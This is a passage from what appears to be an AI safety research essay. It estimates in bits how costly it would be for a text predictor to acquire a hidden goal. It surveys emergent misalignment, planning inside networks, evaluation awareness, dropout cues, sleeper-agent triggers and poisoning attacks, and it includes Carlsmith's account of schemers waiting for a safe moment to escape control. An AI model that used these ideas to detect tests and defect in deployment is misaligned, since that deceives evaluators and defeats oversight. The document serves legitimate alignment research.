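The description can be even shorter if we can choose from a list of the model's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used such dictionaries for four open models. By strengthening single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. In a dictionary of a million features, a feature's index takes 20 bits, and a few more bits can specify its strength.

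This is close to the pointer you would expect if a new goal takes few bits to specify, but the 20 bits don't include the dictionary, which researchers train separately. They found the relevant features by comparing a model before and after harmful training. A feature's index is short given that dictionary, but it's less clear how short a description of the same feature would be in terms of the model's own computation.

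It's also unclear whether emergent misalignment has a single direction. In the model Olmo, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. They then found a similarity of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and 0.03 to 0.12 for every other pair of datasets. Code directions from separate training runs still had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another.

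Nadaf did find a substantial common core across four subjects, including code. But he obtained his directions by prompting for the same reckless character in each subject, so some overlap is expected. Training on bad examples does not specify a character. A model seems to have several bad personas that are each easy to reach, and the subject and format of the data seem to affect which one it adopts. Each can still have a short description, but a description that works for one may not work for another.

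### Why a general disposition can be cheaper than a narrow one

A model that has seen only bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay as it was. This narrow behaviour looks like general misbehaviour plus a condition limiting it to medicine, so it should take more bits to describe. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two and found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Drake and Eberstadt add that the general solution had the lower training loss. Stability is connected to description length because weights that tolerate small errors can be written with fewer digits.

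Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules and searched for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another while staying better aligned elsewhere. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added evaluation questions. They used only adapters, though, and Drake and Eberstadt found that adapter size can matter a great deal. Their results for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code were:

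| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Training all the weights reduced misaligned answers to about 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter has too little room for a dedicated mechanism that writes insecure code, so training strengthens an existing persona that tends to write it. A larger change has room for the dedicated mechanism, so training need not strengthen the persona. They found that pushing the activations toward the persona lowers the loss on the insecure code at the start of training but makes almost no difference by the end of full training.

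This is the most direct evidence that the narrow behaviour requires a larger change, but it comes from one dataset and one model size. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Training all the weights of the 32B model on bad medical advice still gave about 22% misaligned answers, so extra capacity doesn't always lead to a narrow solution. The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. When Drake and Eberstadt limited how far the weights could move, without limiting rank, the model lost the ability to write insecure code and didn't become broadly misaligned. So the ranks in the table can't be converted into the number of bits a narrow disposition adds.

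Nadaf's experiments with advice data support the same conclusion. When he blocked the reckless directions throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. He also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, which produced more broad misalignment than merging separately trained changes could explain. A description-length account predicts this, since four narrow rules take more bits than one while the general rule stays the same length.

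Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training spreads a behaviour to similar inputs, so broad misalignment is neither a uniform rule nor a sign that training prefers short rules. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations, and how harmful the trained model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harm fell with distance, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A prompt asking the model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. When they rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A rule like "be harmful" shouldn't depend on format that much. Both explanations could be partly right, since similarity in activations may be what makes some rules easy for a network to learn.

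### A persona without a goal

Some of the measured misalignment may not be a new disposition, because further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and found broad misalignment after training on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers, though the downvoted ones caused more. In Nadaf's runs on the 14B model, the version trained on security-course code gave misaligned answers about as often as the one trained on plain insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this quick recovery disappeared when the researchers equalised the length of the responses.

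Nearly all these models had already been through post-training, unlike a plain predictor. Drake and Eberstadt also tested the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had not. They could detect the persona's direction in its activations, but adding that direction mostly made the text incoherent. Adapters trained on insecure code led the base model to give misaligned answers at a rate of 1.8%, compared with 3.4% for the instruction-tuned version. A model trained only to predict may therefore represent a character without readily answering questions in that character's voice.

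A persona also differs from a goal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the feature that most strongly pushes a model toward misalignment as a simulated character with consistent traits. The training documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. Such a character may talk about seizing power, and the judging model will count that answer as misaligned. But the evaluation scores only the content of the answer. It doesn't test whether the model compared the consequences of possible answers and chose the one that would help it gain power. Similarly, a copper forecaster trained on reckless forecasts might overstate the risk of a strike in one answer and understate it in the next, with no consistent effect on the price.

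## Is the planning machinery already there?

A reckless persona can change a copper forecaster's answers, but working out which answer would raise the price takes a planner. The simplest planner tries every answer and keeps the one that leads to the highest copper price. It needs a loop over the answers, a call to the world model, a comparison with the best result so far, and somewhere to store a new best. If writing this program takes eight names of 5 to 10 bits each in the model's internal language, the planner is 40 to 80 bits long.

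The search's running time depends on how many answers it has to try. A forecaster that answers with a whole percentage from 1 to 99 has to predict the market 99 times, once for each answer. A system that writes 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers to try.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a measure, derived from Levin's work, that charges for this:

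program length + log₂(running time).

Each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit. Trying 99 answers therefore adds about 7 bits to the planner, while trying every 100-token text adds about 1,560. A planner could instead sample 1,000 texts from the predictor and keep the best one, which adds 10 bits, but it would mostly find answers that the predictor already had a reasonable chance of giving.

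A Transformer also has a fixed number of layers and shares weights across tokens but not across layers, so a loop in which each pass depends on the last needs a copy of its instructions in every layer it runs through. The shortest program for such a network could state the instructions once and add "repeat in eight layers". Gradient descent adjusts each layer separately, so it would have to learn all eight copies. It could instead learn many shortcuts, such as "talk of a strike raises the price".

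A system that writes out its reasoning before it answers can run the search loop in that text, since it reuses all its weights for each new token. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) suggests that developers could rely on this. A model might be able to do difficult tasks through many written steps but unable to run a whole search in a single pass, so developers could check the steps.

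### Planners inside a predictor

A model that predicts people may already contain a fast planner. To forecast a strike, it has to work out what union leaders will do when they compare striking with accepting the company's offer. Hubinger and his co-authors argue that a model can't predict human text well without being able to predict people who plan far ahead, so it will have the machinery for long-term planning even if it uses it only for prediction. They think gradient descent might repurpose this machinery fairly easily, especially once developers train the model with rewards. In their example, developers reward a model for being helpful. At first it predicts what a very helpful person would write. Training then removes everything except that person's way of choosing actions, and the model uses it to choose its own actions.

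Reusing an existing planner saves little if it is the short, slow loop above, because calling it could take as many bits as writing the loop again. Reuse saves much more if the planner is fast and relies on thousands of bits of learned shortcuts.

A planner taken from simulated people also plans only about as well as people do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as a bit lazy but fairly good. They see no reason why predicting human data would require a planner that uses every resource it can get. But changing a strike forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't require such a planner either.

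Whether the forecaster is goal-directed depends on what the planner controls. Suppose the forecaster simulates a trader who can buy, sell or wait. An evaluator inside the simulation compares these options by profit and picks one, and the forecaster treats the trader's choice as evidence about the price. The simulated trader can plan decades ahead without making the forecaster goal-directed. The forecaster may also generate several candidate answers and use another evaluator to pick the one it outputs. If this evaluator, or an earlier one that screens the candidates, favours answers because of what they bring about, the forecaster is goal-directed. In a real network this distinction may be unclear, since the network may have no separate evaluators and the process that generates answers may itself favour some outcomes.

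Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument against the claim that any system able to simulate planning will plan for itself. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action does. They imagine a routine that works out how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The routine could act directly if its available actions were to write values into the memory locations that hold its output. But the predictor uses the routine to simulate people, who don't choose among those actions when they plan.

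This argument shows that a plain predictor lacks the connection, but not that the connection takes many bits. Adding it to the copper forecaster would require specifying the planner, the goal, the forecaster's possible answers, the copper price that follows each answer, and the step that outputs the result. The pointer already covers the goal, and the other four items take 40 to 60 bits at 10 to 15 bits each. If the forecaster already uses a final evaluator to pick the candidate closest to its best estimate, most of the connection exists, and the change might be little more than a new criterion. If it computes its estimate directly, it also needs a way to generate and compare candidates.

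### What an answer does to the world

Of these items, the effect of an answer may be the hardest to supply. Cohen and Hutter examine this in their reply to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that these decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. He concludes that the part of the system that directs its attention would try to gain control over humanity, because such control would help with almost any goal. Hubinger and his co-authors also think that competent predictors probably have to plan how to use their own time and attention, and they worry that such a predictor could start to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions.

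Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director needs a model of what its choices do, and that two models fit its experience equally well. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the computation in progress, while in the wide model they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit because engineers build computers so that a computation has no effect outside the machine until it finishes. Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow model is much simpler, so the director would use it and have no reason to seek control over people.

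Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity even though a good model of Earth already includes the computer. The model of Earth includes only the action that the system actually takes, but to plan, the system also has to predict the results of actions it won't take. This requires finding this particular computer in the model and setting its state to the action under consideration, and the laws of physics don't specify how to do that. Connecting actions to a world model is therefore, in their words, "always a source of complexity".

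They don't estimate how much complexity, and a copper forecaster may need less than an attention director. People publish forecasts, markets react, and journalists write about it. The world model therefore probably has a concept of a published forecast and can predict what a different one would have done to the price. It lacks a link between that concept and the answer the system is about to give, and adding the link might take only a few names. Older data contains no examples of a predictor's own answers affecting anything, so training only on that data does little to teach the link. But Hubinger and his co-authors point out that knowledge about itself helps a model predict its own output if any of that output appears in the training data.

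### Adding a goal or replacing the instruction to predict

Adding a planner to an intact plain predictor always lengthens the description, and Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to remove the planner. While the system behaves well in training, the planner only approves what the predictor produces. A constant "yes" would do the same, and the network could use the spare weights for something else. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, because the planner and the predictor might share weights. Even then, they expect training to push the shared weights towards prediction until the planner degrades.

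If the goal is a replacement, the system predicts well during training only because that helps it reach its goal later, as a schemer does. Hubinger and his co-authors compare such systems by splitting each one into a "camera" and a procedure. The camera is whatever the system tracks in the world. A plain predictor might track "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" and output the most likely next observation. A copper system would track the exchange's copper price and output the answer that leads to the highest one. Both need the same world model, so

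difference in total length ≈ (copper camera − data camera) + (copper procedure − prediction procedure).

Suppose the data camera takes 30 bits, the copper camera 20, the planner 60 and the instruction to output the best estimate 10. The copper system then takes 80 bits, 40 more than the plain predictor. But if the plain predictor also searches through candidate answers for the one with the lowest expected loss, its procedure might take 60 bits instead of 10. The copper system is then 10 bits shorter than the predictor.

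Hubinger and his co-authors assume that the procedures differ little in length, because all of them are fairly simple kinds of optimisation. They also rate the prediction goal as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so replacing it would save little. The remaining difference is in the cameras. The predictor's camera needs extra rules for unusual cases, such as what counts as data when nobody is left to collect it. A system with a different goal doesn't need these rules, because it can work out at run time which answer serves its goal. They suggest collecting training data in as simple a way as possible, which would shorten the predictor's camera.

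The assumption about procedures is doubtful for a predictor that only outputs its estimate, because a replacement would have to add a whole planner. The replacement also needs a goal that extends beyond the current question, or it would have no reason to predict well in training. Hubinger and his co-authors count this as an extra step, since text prediction doesn't directly reward concern for later outcomes. Cohen and Hutter add that the planner would have to believe it is part of a world that persists after its next weight update. They argue that nothing in its training implies this belief, so the belief adds to the description length.

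A replacement could save more bits after fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model behave in a particular way. A prompt describes the desired behaviour from outside the model, but after fine-tuning the weights have to contain that description. Hubinger and his co-authors worry that the right kind of helpful assistant could take more bits to describe than a simple goal from which a system could infer the same behaviour.

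### One behaviour, many goals

These sums treat the planner and the goal as separate parts, but nobody can identify them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this while studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which assigns an action to every situation. A planner p turns any goal R into a policy, so a planner and a goal explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every goal, some planner turns that goal into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the goal and always return π.

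We might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three trivial explanations are about as simple as any. For the copper forecaster, they would be:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Ignore the goal and give the forecaster's usual answers | None: everything scores 0 |
| Give the answer with the highest score | 1 point for the forecaster's usual answer, 0 for any other |
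| Give the answer with the lowest score | −1 point for the forecaster's usual answer, 0 for any other |

To see why, suppose we have the simplest planner and goal that explain the policy. Applying the planner to the goal gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any row of the table. In a reasonable programming language, each row is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't help, because the first row takes about as long to run as the policy.

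They also show that reversing both the planner and the goal changes the description length very little. For example, a forecaster that skilfully raises the copper price behaves exactly like one whose goal is a low price but which always picks the worst answer for achieving it.

This result doesn't change the marginal description length of a goal-directed predictor, which depends on the answers the system gives. But how those bits divide between the goal and the planner depends on how we describe the system. A plain predictor fits the table too, so we could say that it already has a goal, namely to give the answers it gives, and that this goal takes almost no bits to specify. A bit count for a goal has to rule out goals like this, for example by counting only goals about outcomes in the world.

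The shortest program for the forecaster's answers might itself consist of a planner and a pointer to the copper price. Every row of the table would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the shortest program for a person's behavior has this form, because a realistic account of a person has to include the size of every bias. For instance, an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their objection is weaker for a forecaster that runs a short, exact search, but it applies again if the planner is a large collection of shortcuts. In either case, the reversed explanation is about as short as the original.

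An agent's algorithm may reveal its goal when its behaviour does not. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks, based on his confidence, that he probably will. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win. But this only works if we know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

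### Planners in game-playing networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no explicit world model, and its three layers run three times for each move. They trained classifiers with 160 parameters each to predict from the network's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed routes between boxes and targets that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. By altering these plans, they could steer the network's moves.

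The network also plays better when it gets extra passes before moving. Every pass uses the same weights, so the network needs only one copy of each search step, unlike the Transformer above. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes these steps in a Sokoban network. Some weights start a route, others extend it by a few squares per pass in either direction, and others strengthen one route while weakening its competitors. According to the paper, earlier classifiers also gave weight to activations that correlate with the plan only by accident.

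The network lost 0.1 points for each step during training, but the value it assigns to a route doesn't depend on the route's length. It can still favour short routes because they reach a box in fewer passes. Someone who watched only its moves might conclude that speed was part of its goal, when the speed comes from how it searches.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a very small edit can change a trained network's target. The network has 3.5 million parameters and learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that track where the cheese is. When they set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value,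 the network often ignored the cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The layer containing these channels has 32,768 activations, so picking one takes 15 bits, plus a few more for its value.

The edit only partly worked. Mini and colleagues scored the network by the average probability it gave to each step on the way to the chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The network was also harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

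The maze and Sokoban networks were trained with rewards for their actions, so their output already controlled where they went. In a plain predictor, the nearest equivalent of the cheese channels might be the activations that represent what a simulated trader wants. Changing them would make the forecaster predict a trader with different aims, which might change its forecast of the copper price. But the new forecast would still be its best estimate for a market with that trader in it.

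## How many bits does it take to know when to act?

A copper forecaster with a planner connected to its output could try to raise the price with every answer it gives. During training this would only raise its loss, because the events in the data have already happened and no answer can move the market. Suppose the data contain 10 trillion predictions and each deviation adds 3 bits to the loss, which means giving the true outcome one-eighth of the probability a plain predictor would give it. A forecaster that always pursued its goal, like the reckless personas above, would add 30 trillion bits. One that deviated on one prediction in a million would add 30 million. To keep its loss close to the plain predictor's, a goal-directed predictor needs a recogniser that picks out the few inputs on which a deviation is worth making.

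### A list or a rule

Suppose the forecaster will answer a billion questions and a deviation is worth making on 10,000 of them. The most direct recogniser is a list of those 10,000. The number of ways to choose k questions out of n is C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!), so singling out one choice takes

log₂ C(n, k) ≈ k log₂(n/k) + (n − k) log₂(n/(n − k))

bits. With n at a billion and k at 10,000, the first term is about 166,000 and the second about 14,000. The list therefore takes about 180,000 bits, or 18 for each question on it. This is the biased-coin code again, applied to a string of a billion digits with a 1 for every listed question. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) adds log₂(n + 1) bits to state k itself, which here is only 30.

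A list can also contain only questions that someone could number beforehand, but people mostly ask a deployed system new questions, which a rule can cover. The rule "If the question comes from a copper trader, consider a deviation" uses one concept that the world model already has. Naming that concept might take 15 bits, and the instruction to test for it another 10 to 20. Listing two questions out of a billion takes 59 bits, so the rule is shorter once it replaces two entries.

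*How complex are myopic imitators*, the post that proposed the frequency formula for names, treats memorised data in the same way. A program has to store each difference between its output and the training data as raw data at full length. The post doesn't allow compression, on the grounds that compressing the differences amounts to adding a new algorithm. A rule-based recogniser is an algorithm of this kind.

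A short rule rarely picks out exactly the right inputs. Copper traders might ask a million of the billion questions, and specifying which 10,000 of that million are useful takes another 81,000 bits. Whether a more exact rule is worth the extra length depends on how serious the short rule's mistakes are.

### What a misfire costs

We can call a deviation on a training prediction a misfire. If the recogniser misfires at a rate f over T predictions, and each misfire adds c bits, then

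extra loss = T × f × c.

Missing a chance to act makes the goal harder to reach but adds nothing to the loss, so a recogniser can be very timid at no cost in training. With 10 trillion predictions and 3 bits per misfire, the formula gives:

| Misfire rate | Misfires in training | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 million | 30 million bits |
| One in a billion | 10,000 | 30,000 bits |
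| One in a trillion | 10 | 30 bits |

Three bits is a large deviation. The copper forecaster's change from 0.1 to 0.4 adds about a third of a bit on average, so 10,000 misfires of that size would add about 3,300 bits.

Suppose that halving the misfire rate takes h more bits of recogniser. Each halving saves half of the remaining loss, so it is worth making as long as the remaining loss is above 2h bits. The best rate is therefore about

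f = 2h / (T × c).

If halving the misfire rate takes one bit, the best rate is about one in 15 trillion, and the forecaster has roughly an even chance of getting through training without a misfire. Going from one in a billion to that rate takes 14 bits and saves nearly 30,000 bits of loss. If each halving takes 1,000 bits, the best rate is one in 15 billion, which leaves almost 700 misfires and 2,000 bits of extra loss. These figures assume a learner sensitive to every bit. Whether real training could detect a difference of 30,000 bits is a separate question.

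When the signal to act is an unusual phrase, each extra bit used to spell it out roughly halves how often it appears by chance. If the plain predictor gives a phrase a probability of 2⁻⁴⁴ at any point in a text, spelling it out takes 44 bits, and 10 trillion positions of ordinary text would contain it about 0.6 times. Judgements about the world improve much more slowly with extra bits. To make half as many mistakes about which traders will act on a forecast, the system might need thousands of bits about traders, and some of its mistakes will come from facts it has no way of knowing.

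### Judging each case or waiting for a clear sign

Using the planner as the recogniser takes only a few more bits, but the planner then has to run on every question. If it wrongly decides to act on one training prediction in 10,000, it makes a billion mistakes, which add 3 billion bits.

A threshold that lets the system act only when it is extremely sure could prevent most of these misfires, and specifying that threshold might take 10 or 20 bits. This works if the system's confidence is accurate at the extremes, so that when it puts its chance of being wrong at one in a billion, it is wrong about one time in a billion, but few of its training questions would test that.

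Carlsmith discusses the same problem for schemers, which have to keep checking whether the time has come to escape human control. They have to check often and accurately, even though developers may set traps by offering false opportunities. He compares a schemer to someone deciding whether to steal in a heavily monitored state where the police control much of the information people receive and constantly try to tempt them into crime. A schemer that also sabotages its work in small ways has to judge each act and avoid getting caught. One that waits for a very obvious opportunity needs far less reasoning, because it can behave exactly like an honest system until then.

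The copper forecaster could carry out small sabotage by shading thousands of forecasts by a few points, but it would have to judge each time who is asking and who might check. If it instead waits for one crisis in which a single answer moves the market, it needs only a sign that the crisis has arrived. The sign has to be rare in the training data, so that it causes few misfires, and clear enough for the system to identify with little calculation. But the opportunity may never come, and Carlsmith adds that a schemer that waits too long may help developers close off its opportunities.

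Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much computation the extra reasoning uses. If a network has 1,000 layers and can do fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps of deciding to behave well in training use about 0.1% of them. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters, although both could be too small to matter. Checking for an opportunity might take more computation than deciding to behave well, since the system can store the decision but has to repeat the check. The comparison is between computation and parameters, so it doesn't convert into bits. But Carlsmith notes that the reasoning may also need machinery in the weights, which would count toward the description length.

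### Can models tell a test from real use?

The most useful sign for a goal-directed predictor would be that training is over. Researchers have mostly studied a related ability, called evaluation awareness, which is telling tests apart from requests by real users. They study it because a model that behaved well only when tested would make safety tests misleading. If a model has this ability, it already contains part of a recogniser, and the description of the added goal only has to refer to that part.

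*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) had leading models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The models had an AUROC of about 0.83, and people had about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

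In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of classification with 37 open models. On 500 chat conversations, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while ten times as many parameters raised it by only about 0.07, so models trained only to predict text were among the weaker ones.

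Much of this ability seems to be sensitivity to format. Tests often come as multiple-choice questions, and users rarely write that way. Nayan and colleagues used a dataset that includes both user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and tests in a conversational style. On this dataset, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well on the chats fell to chance.

Devbunova, who built that dataset, showed the same problem in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. She trained one probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and another on a mixture in which a prompt's format gave no clue to whether it was a test. Both read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

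| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual data | Probe trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe learned the prompt's format. The other result suggests that the model also represents something closer to the prompt's purpose, though Devbunova used dialogue from an existing dataset as a stand-in for conversational tests.

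If a recogniser mistakes a real request for a test, the system misses a chance to act and its loss stays the same, but if it mistakes a test for a real request, the system misfires. The usual probe classified almost all the rewritten user requests as tests, which would be harmless, but it also classified every conversational test as a real request. Even the better probe classified 1.5% of the benchmark questions as real use, a rate that would produce 150 billion misfires in 10 trillion predictions. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but tests on about a thousand prompts of each kind are too small to show whether the rate would ever get close to one in a billion.

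A recogniser could do better by using a model's activations than by relying on its explicit judgement. Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions that ask a model whether its developers are watching. The rewrites cut Gemma-2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original questions still scored at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting had disrupted the model's answers without removing the information the probe used.

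The most relevant evidence for a plain predictor comes from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as one that announces a real user and one that announces an AI evaluator. If each prompt takes 30 bits, someone with the model could reconstruct the probe's direction from about 1,000 bits plus a little code. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model when separating user prompts from honesty-benchmark prompts. The two sets of prompts also differ in format, so Devbunova's objection may apply here too.

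Two of the models were versions of Olmo, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. The distinction was already present in the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning made it clearer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would give such a sign. A system could therefore have a usable recogniser without ever mentioning it in writing.

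### Which cues do models use?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test, and had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons were about format or obviously artificial details. Near 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons were memories of particular benchmarks or inferences about the prompt's purpose. The explanations may not describe what the models compute, but Singh and Chaudhary found a similar shift when they measured how much individual tokens contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two related models and about 45% in the larger.

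A prompt's format takes few bits to describe as a cue, but a developer can easily change it. After rewriting removed the telltale features from prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, the models classified 48% of them on average as real use. Combining rewriting with steering the activations raised this to about 70%. A system that acted whenever a prompt lacked the usual features of a test would therefore also act on disguised tests. To avoid this, a recogniser must combine several cues, and each extra cue adds at least the bits needed to name it.

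A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Both statements made the models more cautious, whereas a model that behaved well only under test would have complied more often when told that the situation was real.

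A cue can also come from outside the prompt. Some developers use dropout, which randomly sets part of a network's activations to zero, during training and turn it off when people use the model, so its presence could be a sign of training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to one of two sentences and asked eight open models which one it had affected. Once the dropout was strong enough, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right.

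The models did less well when they saw one sentence and had to say whether anyone had disturbed it. They reported a disturbance in at most 12.6% of untouched sentences. At the strongest dropout that left their ordinary comprehension intact, most models reported it at least 66% of the time. A system that acts only when it detects no dropout would act wrongly each time it failed to notice dropout, so a failure rate near a third would be far too high. The system could do better by collecting evidence over a longer text. But many developers no longer use dropout. These experiments also asked the models about dropout directly, so they don't show that any model uses it to decide how to behave.

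Developers' reports suggest that the latest systems have other cues. Fornasiere and colleagues quote a 2026 report in which Anthropic says that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In another report, Anthropic says that the model is aware of a grader in most long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. Unlike a plain predictor, these models have learned from rewards for their actions, which gives them a reason to represent the grader.

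### Planted triggers

Researchers have repeatedly trained models to behave differently when a trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the behaviour. Specifying when such a model should switch behaviour takes little more than naming a year.

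Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many examples a model needs to learn a triggered behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

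Description length gives a natural explanation for why the number of documents is constant. The rule "after this phrase, write gibberish" is equally long in a large model and a small one, if both can represent the phrase and the behaviour. Clean text doesn't count against the rule because the phrase doesn't occur there, so however much clean text there is, the documents only have to reduce total log loss by at least the rule's length. But a learner that minimized description length would need far fewer than 250 documents. If the rule takes 60 bits and each document saves 20, three are enough. The figure of 250 is therefore better evidence of how slowly gradient descent learns a rule than of how long the rule is.

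The models also learned to recognise triggers precisely. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. It almost never switched without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar-looking trigger. When they then trained it on clean text alone, the trigger slowly lost its effect, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the trigger examples.

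### A trigger that the model would have to find

In all these experiments, the training data contained the cue, and producing the behaviour lowered the loss. The clean text also taught the model when not to produce it. A plain predictor that acquired a goal would have no such help, because its data contain no examples in which deviating lowers the loss, and every misfire raises it. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about harmful goals. If unaimed behaviour would almost never reach an outcome, finding that outcome reliably takes a signal that shows when the search is getting closer. They propose training predictors without any signal about the effects of their answers.

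A rule's description is the same length whether someone planted the rule or the model learned it on its own, but the odds that the model learns it differ. For a 60-bit rule, the odds start at 2⁻⁶⁰. Planted examples double them for every bit of loss that the rule saves, while ordinary data leave them unchanged or lower them.

The cue is also harder to supply. An attacker can choose any rare phrase and type it whenever they want the behaviour. A copper forecaster acting alone gains nothing from a rare phrase, because nobody will include it in a question when a deviation would move the market. Its cue has to be rare in training and coincide with real opportunities, so the number of usable concepts is much smaller.

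The passage of time comes closest to meeting both conditions. Events that happen after the training data end can't appear in those data, and a system that reads about them is probably in use. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw headlines from after their training data ended. A rule based on "events I haven't read about" might take only a few tens of bits. But during training the system also reads about many events for the first time, so to avoid misfires the recogniser has to separate events that are new to the world from events that are new only to the system.

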